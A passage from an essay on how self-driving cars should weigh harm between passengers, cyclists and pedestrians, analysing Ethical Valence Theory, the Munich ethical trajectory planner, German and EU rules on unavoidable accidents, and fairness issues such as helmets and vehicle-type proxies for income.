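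The group denied that this would give "greater value to the safety of cyclists" and said it would correct an inequality. The denial is fair where a wider gap only delays drivers, but it is harder to accept when one group's safety has to be traded for another's. Suppose 100 cyclists and 400 car occupants now die each year. One design would reduce these figures to 40 and 150, and another to 20 and 200. The second satisfies the condition about other groups, because 200 is well below 400, but it leads to 220 deaths instead of 190. A regulator who chose it to protect cyclists would be valuing a cyclist's life at more than 2.5 times a car occupant's.

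The experts declined to specify outcomes for dilemmas, where the car is bound to harm someone and its behaviour determines whom. They thought it might be ethically and legally impermissible for a car to select a particular person to hit, and noted that it is hard to identify when ordinary risk management becomes a dilemma. They would accept the car's behaviour by default if it had managed risk properly throughout the approach and no reasonable earlier action would have prevented the dilemma. This position emphasises driving slowly enough, which saves the most people. But it allows the car to hit either the pedestrian or the wall after the burst tyre, so it doesn't settle whether people outside come first.

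### Passengers who fit the argument badly

A seven-year-old riding to school meets none of Kauppinen's conditions. She didn't choose the car, had no alternative and couldn't have judged the risk. She benefits from the ride, but a benefit that her parents arranged is a poor reason to make her bear the danger. If she is alone in the car, the argument from risk creation gives no reason to prefer Janey's life to hers. If her father is sitting beside her, he may be liable, but the car can't drive him into the ravine without taking her too. A discount for every passenger is therefore too broad, and an exception for children would make the weight depend on age.

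An adult in a robotaxi did choose the trip and could perhaps have taken a bus. She seems to meet all three conditions, but Kauppinen also supports his case with Sven Nyholm's comparison of users to supervisors, who share responsibility for those working under them. The comparison fits an owner who maintains the car and installs its updates, but not a rider, who supervises nothing. The company decides how fast the taxi goes and when to repair its brakes, and it earns money from each journey. It can't be injured in the rider's place, but it can run its cars more slowly and accept fewer fares. If creating a danger brings a duty to bear the resulting burdens, the company should do this before anyone gives the rider's injuries less weight.

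People in another car are also outside the automated car, but like its passenger, they chose to travel in a heavy machine. They too benefit from car travel and put others at risk, so neither consideration gives them priority over the passenger. Giving them strict priority could even increase the harm. If two automated cars meet on a narrow road and each puts the other's occupants first, both may drive into the ditch when only one needed to.

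But equal weights can also treat other cars' occupants unfairly. Goodall describes a patent for a car that adjusts its position within its lane. A system that maximised overall safety would move away from a large truck on one side and towards a small car on the other, because hitting the small car would do less damage. Over millions of miles, people in small cars would have slightly more crashes and truck drivers slightly fewer, without anyone's consent. The argument from risk creation favours the people in the small car, since the truck creates more of the danger.

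Discounting a passenger's injuries is hardest to justify when her choice made the road safer. Suppose that on a certain journey a human-driven car has a 10-in-a-million chance of seriously injuring somebody outside it, an automated car 2 in a million, and a bus 1 in a million for each person aboard. A woman who takes the automated car instead of driving herself lowers the risk to others by 8 in a million, while one who takes it instead of the bus raises that risk by 1 in a million. Kauppinen's conditions treat both women alike if each could have taken the bus without undue burden. Yet it seems perverse to discount the first woman's injuries because of a decision that reduced the risk to the cyclist her car is about to hit. Her injuries should at least be discounted less than a human driver's, though the car cannot determine how she would otherwise have travelled.

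## The view that several claims should be weighed together

Giving everyone's harm equal weight leaves out who caused the danger, and always putting passengers or people outside the car first leaves out other things that matter. Some designers have concluded that a car should weigh several considerations together, according to how strong each one is in the case at hand. Groups in Paris and Munich have worked this idea out in enough detail to program it.

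### Claims, valences and profiles

The Paris group's approach, Ethical Valence Theory, starts from the idea that every road user has a claim on the car not to be harmed (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2020, *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*). The worse the injury someone would suffer, the stronger the claim. Each claim is a pro tanto reason, meaning it counts in favour of an action but can be outweighed by stronger reasons.

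Claims alone would make the car recipient-blind, since they depend only on severity. The theory adds a valence, which represents how acceptable the public would find it to protect one kind of person rather than another. Evans and colleagues give an example with six classes, from the highest valence to the lowest:

| Class | Road user |
|---|---|
| A | Pedestrian aged 0–18 |
| B | Pedestrian aged 65 or over |
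| C | Vehicle passenger aged 0–18 |
| D | Vehicle passenger aged 65 or over |
| E | Pedestrian aged 18–65 |
| F | Vehicle passenger aged 18–65 |

This order follows surveys in which people in Western countries preferred to spare the young and the vulnerable. The theory doesn't depend on this order, and a designer could drop age and keep only the type of road user.

The last element is a moral profile, a rule for settling conflicts between the people in the car and those outside. Under "risk-averse altruism", the car protects whoever has the highest valence, as long as the danger to its passengers isn't severe. Under "threshold egoism", it protects its passengers, as long as the danger to someone with a higher valence isn't severe. Both profiles resemble a precedence order in which the person who comes first loses priority if the other would be hurt badly enough.

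Evans and colleagues also use the profiles to account for the passenger's special claim. They think a passenger may reasonably expect some partiality from a car that acts on her behalf in traffic, but they treat this as one factor among several.

It is unclear how the number of people should count in the theory. The theory borrows from contractualism, on which a principle must be justifiable to each person separately, so it rules out adding different people's claims together. Yet when comparing groups, the car favours the one with more people in the high classes. A second child in a vehicle can therefore raise that vehicle's valence, even though the two children's claims can't be added together.

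### A child, a wall and another car

To measure harm, Evans and colleagues multiply the change in a person's velocity by a constant for vulnerability:

harm = vulnerability constant × change in velocity

The constant is 1 / (1 − *P*), where *P* is the probability of a serious injury. A collision counts as severe if the change in velocity is above 25 km/h for a pedestrian, 28 km/h for a car's occupants in a frontal crash, or 20 km/h for a car's occupants when they are hit on the driver's side. For vehicle occupants, the chance of an injury of grade 3 or worse reaches 10% at roughly these values.

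In the worked example, an automated car is travelling at 54 km/h with a young passenger and two adults aboard. It can go straight and hit a young pedestrian, swerve left into a small Citroën carrying a young passenger and an old one, or swerve right into a wall. The pedestrian has the highest valence, followed by the people in the Citroën and then those in the automated car.

If the car steers towards the pedestrian, it has an 80% chance of hitting the pedestrian, a 10% chance of hitting the Citroën and a 10% chance of hitting the wall. The harm to its occupants would be 0 if it hit the pedestrian, 8.77 if it hit the Citroën and 15.80 if it hit the wall, so their expected harm is 0.1 × 8.77 + 0.1 × 15.80, or about 2.46. The other figures come from similar calculations.

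| Car aims at | Its own occupants | Citroën's occupants | Pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citroën | 7.02 | 15.12 | 1.57 |
| Pedestrian | 2.46 | 1.68 | 12.57 |
| Wall | 12.64 | 0 | 1.57 |

With the altruistic profile, the car hits the child pedestrian. Hitting either the wall or the Citroën would put the car's own passengers in severe danger, so the profile switches to protecting them. With the egoistic profile, the car drives into the wall, because hitting either the child or the Citroën would put someone with a higher valence in severe danger.

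Evans and colleagues then halve the car's speed to 27 km/h, and both choices reverse. Neither collision is severe at that speed, so the altruistic car hits the wall and the egoistic car hits the pedestrian to spare its passengers.

The altruistic profile's response to speed is hard to defend. The faster the car is going, the more dangerous hitting the wall is for its passengers, and above the threshold the profile treats this as a reason to hit the child instead. But speed also makes the car dangerous to her. If anything, people who travel faster down a street should accept more of the danger. The threshold also makes a very small difference in speed decisive, since a crash into the wall at 29 km/h counts as severe and one at 27 km/h doesn't.

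The harm figures are doubtful. Dividing each harm by its change in velocity gives a vulnerability constant of about 1.11 both for the pedestrian struck at 51 km/h and for the belted passengers who hit a wall at 51 km/h. The two collisions therefore get almost the same harm score, 15.7 and 15.8, although only the passengers are protected by a metal frame and airbags. Evans and colleagues call their way of setting the constant imperfect and use it only for illustration. But if severity doesn't reflect the pedestrian's lack of protection, the valence has to make up for it, and severity and valence can no longer be judged separately.

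### When a valence becomes a weight

In the 2020 version, valences are ranks, and they affect the car's choice only when every available action would endanger someone or break a traffic rule. *Automated Driving Without Ethics* turns them into weights and applies them in ordinary driving too. Getting close to another road user carries a penalty, which is larger if that person's claim is stronger than the passengers'. The car therefore slows down or leaves a wider gap long before a crash is likely.

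For unavoidable collisions, the chapter offers three decision rules:

- The contractarian rule, based on Rawls, minimises the largest weighted harm while keeping everyone else's harm below a danger threshold. The car must also obey traffic law and must not endanger people who are uninvolved, for instance by driving onto the pavement. If it can't keep people below the threshold, their valences decide who has the strongest claim to a lower harm.
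- The utilitarian rule adds up everyone's weighted harm and picks the action with the lowest total.
- The egalitarian rule also adds up weighted harms, but first multiplies each by a variance, so that very uneven outcomes cost more.

The utilitarian rule uses the scoring formula from the cyclist example, in which the car brakes once the weight on the passenger exceeds about 1.29. Under the contractarian rule, ignoring the danger threshold, the car brakes once the passenger's 8 points multiplied by that weight exceed the cyclist's 10, which happens above a weight of 1.25.

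The egalitarian rule is less clear, because the variance could measure how one person's harm differs across actions or how harm differs between people within an action. The passenger's weight would have to exceed about 2.1 on the first reading and 2.4 on the second. A passenger weight of 1.5 therefore makes the car brake under two of the rules and steer under the third, so the weight alone doesn't show how strongly a car favours its passenger.

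The rules' results also depend on what counts as a road user. With equal weights and the figures for the child and the wall, the utilitarian rule gives totals of 14.2 for the wall and 16.7 for the pedestrian if each vehicle counts once, so the car hits the wall. If each occupant counts separately, the totals are 39.5 and 23.3, and the car hits the pedestrian. She would then need a weight of about 2.5 for the rule to send the car into the wall. A programmer could easily choose how to count occupants without noticing that the choice decides who is hit.

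### How the Munich planner chooses a path

The planner from the Technical University of Munich deals with ordinary driving and emergencies in the same way. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe four steps:

1. The planner generates many possible trajectories, or paths with a speed at each point, and estimates every road user's risk on each of them.
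2. It sorts the trajectories into four levels of validity. One that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk can't be fully valid.
3. It calculates a cost for each trajectory in the highest level available.
4. It carries out the cheapest one for a single time step, then starts again.

The estimate of risk combines a collision probability with a severity between 0 and 1. A neural network predicts where other road users will go and how uncertain those predictions are. Severity depends on each party's change in velocity, which the planner calculates from both parties' masses and speeds and the angle between their paths. Suppose a 1,500 kg car at 36 km/h hits a cyclist who is crossing its path at 18 km/h and weighs 90 kg with the bicycle. The cyclist's velocity changes by about 38 km/h and the car's by about 2 km/h.

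Equations fitted to American crash records then convert the change in velocity into a probability of an injury of grade 3 or worse, with one equation for people in vehicles and another for pedestrians and cyclists. A cyclist's lack of a protective vehicle body therefore raises the severity of the harm, not the weight given to the cyclist, which avoids counting vulnerability twice. The model does not include age or sex.

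The planner uses the maximum acceptable risk as a filter. If overtaking a cyclist would exceed it and the car could stay behind, the car must do so, however much time overtaking would save. When no trajectory is valid, the planner ignores comfort and progress and considers only risk. Geisslinger and colleagues don't set a value for the maximum. *Maximum acceptable risk as criterion for decision making* (2023) tries to find one by comparing automated cars with other kinds of transport, and reports, based on 2,000 simulated scenarios, that lower limits can reduce risk.

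### Four terms and a cyclist

The cost of risk has four terms. Each of the first three has a coefficient, which sets how much that principle matters compared with the others:

- The Bayes term is the average risk across all road users.
- The equality term is the average difference in risk between pairs of road users.
- The maximin term is the largest severity anyone could suffer, whatever its probability. The planner raises it to a power, γ, of at least 1, which shrinks it because such injuries are usually unlikely.
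- The responsibility term is subtracted from the rest. It multiplies a road user's risk by a number, *r*, between 0 and 1, that reflects the person's responsibility for the danger. It uses the same coefficient as the Bayes term.

In the cyclist example, we can set the severity of the serious injury to 1 and all the coefficients to 1. Without any responsibility, the costs are:

| Term | Brake in lane | Steer into barrier |
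|---|---|---|
| Bayes | 0.055 | 0.045 |
| Equality | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Maximin | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 1.145 | 1.115 |

The car steers into the barrier. These three terms do not depend on who suffers the harm, because swapping the passenger's figures with the cyclist's leaves every number in the table unchanged. Only the responsibility term assigns a number to a particular person, so only that term can make the planner's choice depend on who is harmed.

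The planner can hold a road user responsible for a collision in three ways. Road users are responsible if they broke traffic rules, which the planner detects by calculating the area they could legally reach and checking whether the collision lies outside it. A driver who had room to avoid the collision, such as the one behind in a rear-end crash, is also responsible. Finally, every motorised road user gets a small amount of responsibility based on the vehicle's mass, which quantifies the argument from creating danger.

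The car brakes if the swerving cyclist's responsibility, *r*, is high enough, but the threshold depends on how we read the formula. As printed, the responsibility term is a sum over road users, and the car brakes once *r* exceeds 1/3. But according to the text, an *r* of 1 would cancel that person's whole share of the Bayes term, which is an average. This makes sense only if the responsibility term is also an average, in which case *r* must exceed 2/3.

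The intended formula almost certainly uses the average. With the sum, the Bayes and responsibility terms together would reward extra danger to the cyclist once *r* was above 1/2, or above 1/10 with ten road users. Geisslinger and colleagues say they share the coefficient between the terms so that the planner never chooses to endanger responsible people for no benefit.

The preprint's formula for the total also contains a clear misprint. It subtracts the Bayes term, which would cancel that term out, but the text describes subtracting the responsibility term. The list of symbols in Geisslinger (2024), *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, supports the text because it has a separate entry for the cost of responsibility.

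A simple responsibility discount changed the choice when the cyclist's *r* reached 2/9, but the planner's choice changes only at 0.67, which is three times as high. The equality term causes the difference, because it ignores responsibility and still favours steering. If the passenger also gets an *r* of 0.1 for travelling in a heavy vehicle, the cyclist's threshold rises to about 0.74. The planner therefore continues to protect people who have made a mistake unless their share of the fault is large, which seems right when a car has a fraction of a second to judge them.

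The equality term has a worse effect. Suppose the car could steer into the barrier in a clumsier way that left the passenger's danger at 8% but raised the cyclist's from 1% to 8%. Nobody would gain. The Bayes term would rise from 0.045 to 0.08, but the equality term would fall from 0.07 to 0. Leaving out the maximin term, which is the same either way, the total would drop from 0.115 to 0.08, so the planner would choose the clumsier manoeuvre. Philosophers call this levelling down. It can happen whenever the coefficient for equality is more than half the one for the Bayes term, so a designer who includes equality should keep its coefficient below that level.

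Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) made a related criticism in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) summarises it as the criticism that the planner takes some principles out of context, and that they directly oppose each other in certain scenarios. Conflict alone isn't a fault, since it is the reason people weigh claims together. The point about context is stronger, because Rawls's maximin gives the worst-off position priority over the total and loses that priority when it becomes one number in a sum. The planner's version of maximin also ignores probability, so a one-in-a-million chance of a grave injury counts as much as a certain one.

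### What the simulations tested

Geisslinger and colleagues compared their planner with a selfish one, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard one, which ignored risk. They ran each planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios on city streets, country roads and motorways from the United States, Europe and China. Some scenarios were recorded from real traffic and others were built to be dangerous. They gave all the principles they tested the same coefficient.

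Most risks were close to zero under every planner, so the team compared the 100 highest values for each group of road users. The risk to the automated car was similar under the ethical and selfish planners, but the risk to other road users was significantly lower under the ethical planner, especially for pedestrians and cyclists. They still faced more risk than people in vehicles because a collision would injure them more. The ethical planner shifted some risk onto the car, but it reduced the risk to pedestrians and cyclists by more than it increased the risk to the car's occupants.

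The crashes in the simulations give less support, because the total harm to people outside the car was about the same under the two planners. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this partly to the small number of crashes and partly to inaccuracies in the risk model. But if the risk model is inaccurate, the lower risk figures it produced are also less reliable.

The team left the responsibility term out of the test because the simulated road users followed fixed paths and didn't react to the car. The researchers therefore never evaluated the only part of the planner that weighs risk differently depending on who bears it. The results show what a car can achieve by counting everyone's risk instead of just its own, but not whether discounting a careless person's risk is fair, or whether it would make people more careful, as Geisslinger and colleagues hope. TUM (2023) announced in February that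 it would test the software on the road, where people can react to the car, using a research vehicle called EDGAR.

### Risk from the other person's position

Tolksdorf and colleagues object that planners usually estimate danger only from the automated car's position. Suppose the car overtakes a slower vehicle through the other driver's blind spot and cuts in ahead. The automated car has tracked the slower vehicle throughout and rates the manoeuvre as safe, but the other driver hasn't seen it coming and may see the danger very differently.

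For each road user the automated car might collide with, the planner calculates two risks, one from the car's side and one from that road user's. These can differ because the same crash may injure one party more, or because one party knows less about what the other will do. The planner then minimises one of three costs. The egoistic cost includes only the risk to the car's occupants, the altruistic cost includes only the risks to others, and the collective cost averages the two, giving both sides of each encounter equal weight.

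The experiment used 683 scenarios, of which 547 took place at a T-junction, 71 involved merging, and 65 came from recordings of an American highway. There is no good model of what other drivers expect an automated car to do, so Tolksdorf and colleagues set this uncertainty by hand to low, moderate or high. They simulated each scenario seven times, once with the egoistic cost and three times with each of the other two costs.

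Compared with the egoistic planner, the collective one reduced the risk cost for each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3% and increased the car's own by 7.5% to 8.7%. The car lost little time. At the T-junction, it travelled about 52 metres on average under both planners. In one merging scenario, the car using the collective planner entered a narrow gap when other road users could easily predict its path, and waited for a wider one when they couldn't.

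The altruistic planner did worst overall. It put the car at much greater risk but did not consistently make others much safer than the collective planner did. This counts against ignoring the passenger altogether, which hardly anyone proposes. The experiment tested only the two extremes and the midpoint, so it provides no evidence about moderate weights, such as 1.5 for the passenger or for a cyclist.

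Its results also have limits that matter for cyclists. The percentages measure a quantity that the planner was built to minimise, not injuries. The other road users didn't react to the car, and the scenarios concern vehicles that turn, merge and follow lanes. The severity model, based on kinetic energy, captured only part of the difference between the two sides of a crash, and Tolksdorf and colleagues expect a better model to make the risks more unequal. Their claim that the Munich planner accounts for none of these asymmetries is too strong, because the planner's harm model gives a car and a cyclist very different changes in velocity.

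If the driver in the blind-spot example might be startled and swerve, a correct estimate of the collision probability should already include that. If she would only be frightened, that is a different kind of harm, which a designer could score as a separate ethical feature. Adding her uncertainty to the risk of injury mixes the two harms. But until cars can predict how surprised people will behave, driving more cautiously near someone who can't see the car is a sensible rule of thumb.

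### Moral choices inside the coefficients

Every design that adds claims together is open to the objection that it turns moral choices into technical-looking numbers whose implications few people could explain. People can understand and argue about a rule such as "passengers first", even if it is wrong.

The coefficient for equality in the Munich planner is a good example. It seems to have nothing to do with fault. Yet if the other coefficients stay at 1 and the responsibility term is an average, it determines how responsible the cyclist must be before the car brakes:

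| Coefficient for equality | Car brakes if the cyclist's *r* exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0.67 |
| 1.75 or more | Never |

The power γ in the maximin term is even harder to interpret. Suppose the passenger's injury from the barrier has a severity of 0.6 and every other injury has a severity of 0.5. Leaving responsibility aside, the Bayes and equality terms together favour steering by 0.003. The maximin term favours braking by 0.1 if γ is 1, by about 0.005 if γ is 10, and by less than 0.0005 if γ is 15. So the car brakes when γ is 10 but steers into the barrier when γ is 15. An engineer might change γ to make the planner run more smoothly without realising that this moves the danger from one person to another.

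Defenders reply that the numbers make moral choices visible. Every car divides danger somehow, but nobody can find where this happens in a human driver's reflexes or in a network trained on them. In a weighted sum, anyone can look up the coefficient, change it and see what the car does. Outsiders can do this with the Munich planner, because its code is public as TUMFTM's *EthicalTrajectoryPlanning*. Poszler (2024), in *Integrating ethical principles into AI systems*, lists which value-laden terms in a decision model for self-driving cars still need a technical definition.

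I think the reply is right that people can inspect the coefficients, but it overstates how much they would understand by doing so. Anyone can read that the coefficient for equality is 1, but it took a calculation to discover that this triples the fault required of a cyclist or can reward a manoeuvre that helps nobody. The public code also belongs to a research project, and a manufacturer might keep its own settings secret. Geisslinger and colleagues left the coefficients for society to agree on in future, and Geisslinger later used a survey to set them, but people can't sensibly agree to numbers whose effects they haven't seen.

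*Automated Driving Without Ethics* suggests that designers first choose a set of standard cases and the result they want in each, then look for weights that produce those results. This order is better because it lets people argue about whether a car should hit the wall or the cyclist, which they can judge much better than the value of an exponent. Several sets of weights may fit the chosen cases but give different results in others, so the designers should also publish what the car does in cases they didn't use to set the weights.

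## Fairness: which differences between people may count

Standard cases for choosing a self-driving car's weights might include a child, a pensioner, a motorcyclist without a helmet and the owner of a cheap car. Someone has to decide whether the car may consider age, helmet use or the value of a person's car before anyone can say what it should do in these cases. Giving the same harm unequal weight always means treating people differently, and this is discrimination when it wrongs the people it puts at a disadvantage.

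### Role, choice and justification

The simplest test separates roles from personal characteristics. People take up and leave roles such as riding in the car, walking beside it or swerving in front of it several times a day, but their age, sex and disabilities stay the same whichever role they are in. A rule based on roles therefore spreads its disadvantages, at least among people who both ride and walk, whereas a rule that gives less weight to harm suffered by disabled people burdens the same people every time.

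A person's role may count only if it concerns the danger itself. Few people would want a self-driving car to protect a surgeon because she is on her way to an operation. Some people also can't change roles. A blind man who can't afford taxis is nearly always on foot, so a rule that counts against pedestrians affects him much as a rule against blind people would.

Another test is whether the person could have chosen otherwise. It explains why fault seems a fairer ground than sex, since a cyclist who swerved without looking could have looked. It rules out penalising people for their age and, in most cases, for being poor. Vulnerability is only sometimes a choice, because some people cycle for pleasure and others cycle because they can't afford a car.

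Choice doesn't make every distinction fair, though. A motorcyclist chooses to wear a helmet, but that is no reason for a self-driving car to hit her. A car can also fairly respond to a trait that someone didn't choose, for example by waiting longer for a man with a walking frame. Asking whether a person chose a trait works best as a limit on penalties. A car shouldn't put someone in extra danger because of something she couldn't help, or because of a choice that endangered nobody.

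The most demanding test is whether anyone could justify the rule to the person who does worst under it. *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), a report by a commission that Germany's transport minister appointed, uses a version of this test. It argues that programming vehicles to minimise the number of victims could be justifiable if doing so lowers the risk to every road user "in equal measure". Nobody knows in advance whom the program will harm, so even its eventual victims stood to benefit from it beforehand. The report compares this to compulsory vaccination, which lowers everyone's risk but harms a few people who can't be identified in advance.

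Taken literally, "in equal measure" asks too much. Suppose two programs replace human drivers, with these invented chances of serious injury per million journeys:

| Who drives | Passenger | Pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 10 | 10 |
| Automated car, passengers first | 3 | 8 |
| Automated car, equal weights | 5 | 4 |

Neither program lowers both risks equally. Requiring only that everyone be safer than with human drivers doesn't help to choose between the programs, because both pass. A more useful test compares the objections each person could make. Under the passenger-first program, the pedestrian can object that equal weights would lower her risk by another 4 points. Under equal weights, the passenger can object only that the passenger-first program would lower the passenger's risk by another 2. Equal weights are therefore easier to justify to the passenger than the passenger-first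 program is to the pedestrian.

The three tests give different answers for the differences that people most often propose to count:

| Difference | Role or characteristic | Could the person have chosen otherwise? | Could anyone justify the rule to the loser? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riding in the car | Role | Usually, but not a child | Hardly, to someone who never rides |
| Fault | Role | Usually | Yes, if the car judges correctly and the discount is modest |
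| Vulnerability | Role for a cyclist, characteristic for a frail person | Sometimes | Often, since the car creates the danger |
| Age | Characteristic | No | Disputed |
| Wealth | Characteristic | Mostly not | No |

Of the differences between people, fault has the strongest case for counting. The reckless cyclist could have kept full protection by looking first, and only she could have done so. Giving her harm less weight might also discourage recklessness. Lütge, Poszler and colleagues (2021), in *AI4People*, a set of guidelines for the car industry, warn that jaywalking may increase once people know that automated cars keep a safe distance. But a discount for fault can deter only people who know about it and have it in mind, which excludes a child chasing a ball, so the case for it has to rest on fairness between the cyclist and the passenger.

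### Rule 9 and the German Road Traffic Act

The ethics commission set out 20 rules, and rule 9 concerns accidents that the car can't avoid. It has four parts:

- It strictly prohibits any distinction based on personal features, and lists age, gender and physical or mental constitution.
- It prohibits offsetting victims against one another.
- It says that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable.
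- It forbids people who take part in creating the risks of traffic to sacrifice people who are not involved.

The second and third parts of Rule 9 are in tension. In a 2006 judgment on the Aviation Security Act, the Federal Constitutional Court held that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others, because that would turn them into mere instruments. The ethics commission follows this judgment but thinks programming is different as long as nobody can yet identify the victims. It also finds it reasonable to save as many people as possible when several are already in imminent danger, though its members did not fully agree on this and asked for further study. A car that swerves into a wall, killing its one occupant to spare four pedestrians, follows a program written before anyone knew who would be aboard, but it also sacrifices one person to save four. Rule 9 doesn't settle which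 of these facts determines whether such a program is allowed.

The report rejects any duty for passengers to die for others. In one of its cases, a car on a hillside road comes upon several children playing. A human driver might choose to drive over the cliff, but a programmer who decides this in advance takes that choice away from the person in the car. Protecting innocent people therefore doesn't automatically take priority over protecting the passenger. The exception is the fourth part of rule 9, which protects uninvolved people.

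Parliament turned only some of this into law when it passed the Act on autonomous driving in July 2021. Section 1e of the amended Road Traffic Act requires a car to have an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce damage. If the system can't avoid harming one legally protected interest or another, it must give human life the highest priority. If it can't avoid endangering one human life or another, it may not weight them further by personal characteristics. The Act does not repeat the ban on offsetting victims or the special protection for uninvolved people.

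The Act doesn't define personal characteristics either, as Kriebitz, Max and Lütge (2022) point out in *The German Act on Autonomous Driving*. They ask whether a car may hit a jaywalker rather than somebody obeying the law, and doubt that obeying the law in a given situation is a characteristic comparable to age or ethnicity. The explanatory memorandum in the German government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (Bundesregierung, 2021), supports them, because it gives the same examples as rule 9, and all of these are traits of a person's body or mind. The wording therefore seems to leave room for a responsibility discount. Kriebitz and colleagues also find the Act unclear about whether the number of people at risk may count. They think it plausible that the Act follows the ethics commission in refusing to offset lives,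 but they want lawmakers to say so.

Rule 9's ban on "distinction" may also cover more than the Act's ban on "weighting". Suppose a car gives everyone a weight of 1 but estimates that a collision is more likely to kill an old man than a young one, and so steers towards the young one. Rule 9 forbids this, because the choice depends on age. It is less clear whether the Act does, because the car has used age to estimate a risk and has not weighted anybody's life. The safer reading is that the Act forbids it too, since the choice of victim still depends on age.

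Both texts limit the ban to emergencies. In ordinary traffic, a car may still slow down near a school or give a frail pedestrian more time. Under the ethics commission's rule 5, cars should pose as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users.

The Act doesn't rank passengers against people outside the car. When an automated car can't continue safely, it must put itself into a "minimal-risk state", usually by stopping. The German government's draft defined this state by the greatest possible safety for other road users and third parties. Parliament added the vehicle's occupants in the version it passed, which Kriebitz and colleagues quote, so the definition covers everyone the manoeuvre might endanger.

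### European, UN and British rules

The European Union is more explicit about passengers. Its Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, which sets technical requirements for approving fully automated vehicles, contains nearly the same ban on weighting people by personal characteristics when a risk to human life is unavoidable. It also says the car may not prioritize protecting the people inside it over protecting those outside.

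| Text | Personal characteristics | People inside and outside |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 9 (2017) | No distinction in unavoidable accidents | Those who create traffic risks may not sacrifice the uninvolved |
| Section 1e (2021) | No weighting when one life or another is at stake | No ranking |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | No weighting when one life or another is at stake | People outside may not rank below people inside |

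The European rule plainly excludes an order of precedence that puts passengers first. It probably also excludes giving passengers a weight of 1.5, since that treats the same danger as less important when it falls on somebody outside the car. The rule doesn't stop a car from putting people outside first, but the ethics commission's view that passengers owe nobody their lives would count against it. Following both would give passengers and other road users nearly equal weights, with extra protection for the uninvolved.

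These texts also rule out some designs researchers have proposed. The six classes in Ethical Valence Theory break the ban because they rank people partly by age. Without age, the theory would have only two classes, pedestrians and passengers. The European rule would allow it to favor pedestrians over passengers, but not the reverse.

Other rules concern the overall level of safety. A 2020 framework document from the UN Economic Commission for Europe, as quoted by Kriebitz and colleagues, says that an automated vehicle "shall not cause any non-tolerable risk". It does not specify who has to find the risk tolerable. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to issue a Statement of Safety Principles. The principles must aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and roads safer as a result. In June 2025, the government asked for evidence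 on what the statement should contain.

A standard for overall safety can hide a loss to one group. Suppose careful human drivers would injure 10 pedestrians and 30 car occupants over a certain distance, while automated cars would injure 14 pedestrians and 12 occupants over the same distance. Total injuries fall from 40 to 26, but pedestrian injuries rise by 40%. The British statement could prevent this only if it required a safety test for each kind of road user as well as for everybody together.

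### The motorcyclist with the helmet

A car can obey all these bans and still treat people unfairly. In Goodall's example, a car that minimises harm would hit a motorcyclist wearing a helmet rather than one without, because the rider with the helmet is more likely to survive. If it had to hit one of two other cars, it would hit the one with the better safety rating. Goodall objects that in both cases the car targets people who paid for their safety and spares those who didn't.

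The car gives the riders equal weights, so the unfairness enters through severity. Suppose the collision would kill a rider with a helmet 20% of the time and one without a helmet 35% of the time. If the riders are equally protected, the car chooses at random. A rider's chance of dying in such an emergency is then:

| Rider and car | Other rider has a helmet | Other rider has none |
|---|---|---|
| Helmet, car minimises deaths | 10% | 20% |
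| No helmet, car minimises deaths | 0% | 17.5% |
| Helmet, car ignores helmets | 10% | 10% |
| No helmet, car ignores helmets | 17.5% | 17.5% |

If the car minimises deaths, a rider is safer without a helmet, whatever the other rider does. But if both riders go without, each faces a 17.5% risk, compared with 10% if both wear helmets. If the car ignores helmets, wearing one always makes a rider safer.

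The effect on behaviour would be small. A helmet takes 15 points off the risk in an ordinary crash and adds at most 10 in one of these emergencies, so it would stop being worthwhile only if at least 60% of a rider's crashes were of this kind. The better objection is that the careful rider has done what everyone asks of her, and the car hits her because of it. Choosing her for that reason fails the test of justification, because nobody could tell her that she should have been less careful.

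When one rider has a helmet and the other doesn't, ignoring helmets and choosing at random raises expected deaths from 0.2 to 0.275. In his 2016 paper, Goodall considers whether a car should ignore some information when making decisions and whether maximising safety is too simple a goal. Ignoring helmets seems worth the added risk, since such emergencies are rare and that risk falls on the rider who could have worn one.

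A self-driving car should ignore precautions, such as a rider's helmet, that endanger nobody else and that the other person could easily have taken. It should still count a pedestrian's injury as more severe because she has no metal frame around her. The occupants of a car paid for their protection too, which seems to be a reason to ignore it as well. But a car's mass protects them partly by making collisions worse for others, and a pedestrian has no comparable protection to put on.

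Personal characteristics also affect severity. Goodall quotes the traffic researcher Leonard Evans, who compared drivers in American records of fatal crashes. In a collision between identical cars, a woman is 28% more likely to die than a man of similar age, a 70-year-old three times as likely as a 20-year-old, and a drunk driver twice as likely as a sober one. A car with facial recognition could use these figures, and if it minimised deaths, it would aim at young, sober men. The sober driver has the same complaint as the rider with the helmet. The young man can object that the car singled him out for his age and sex, which rule 9 forbids even though the statistics are correct.

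### Small cars, trucks and money

A rule can also be unfair by proxy. A proxy is a feature that tends to go with another one, so a rule about the first ends up sorting people by the second. The type of car someone drives is a proxy for income, and an automated car can quickly recognise the type of car.

This could happen with the lane-position patent that Goodall discusses, which Dmitri Dolgov and Christopher Urmson obtained in 2014. The patent describes an automated car that moves away from a truck and towards a small car, though Goodall only presumes that the motive is to make a crash less severe. A car 1.8 metres wide, centred in a lane 3.6 metres wide, has 90 centimetres on each side. If it moves 30 centimetres towards the small car, it has 120 centimetres on the truck's side and 60 on the small car's side.

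Goodall's other case concerns crash compatibility, which measures how much damage one type of vehicle does to another in a collision. A car might keep a longer gap behind vehicles with poor compatibility, which are usually heavy and do unusual damage. Over time, a disproportionate share of its crashes would involve smaller, cheaper cars. Goodall notes that if people on low incomes own most of these cars, many could see the behaviour as discriminatory, although its designers intended only to improve safety.

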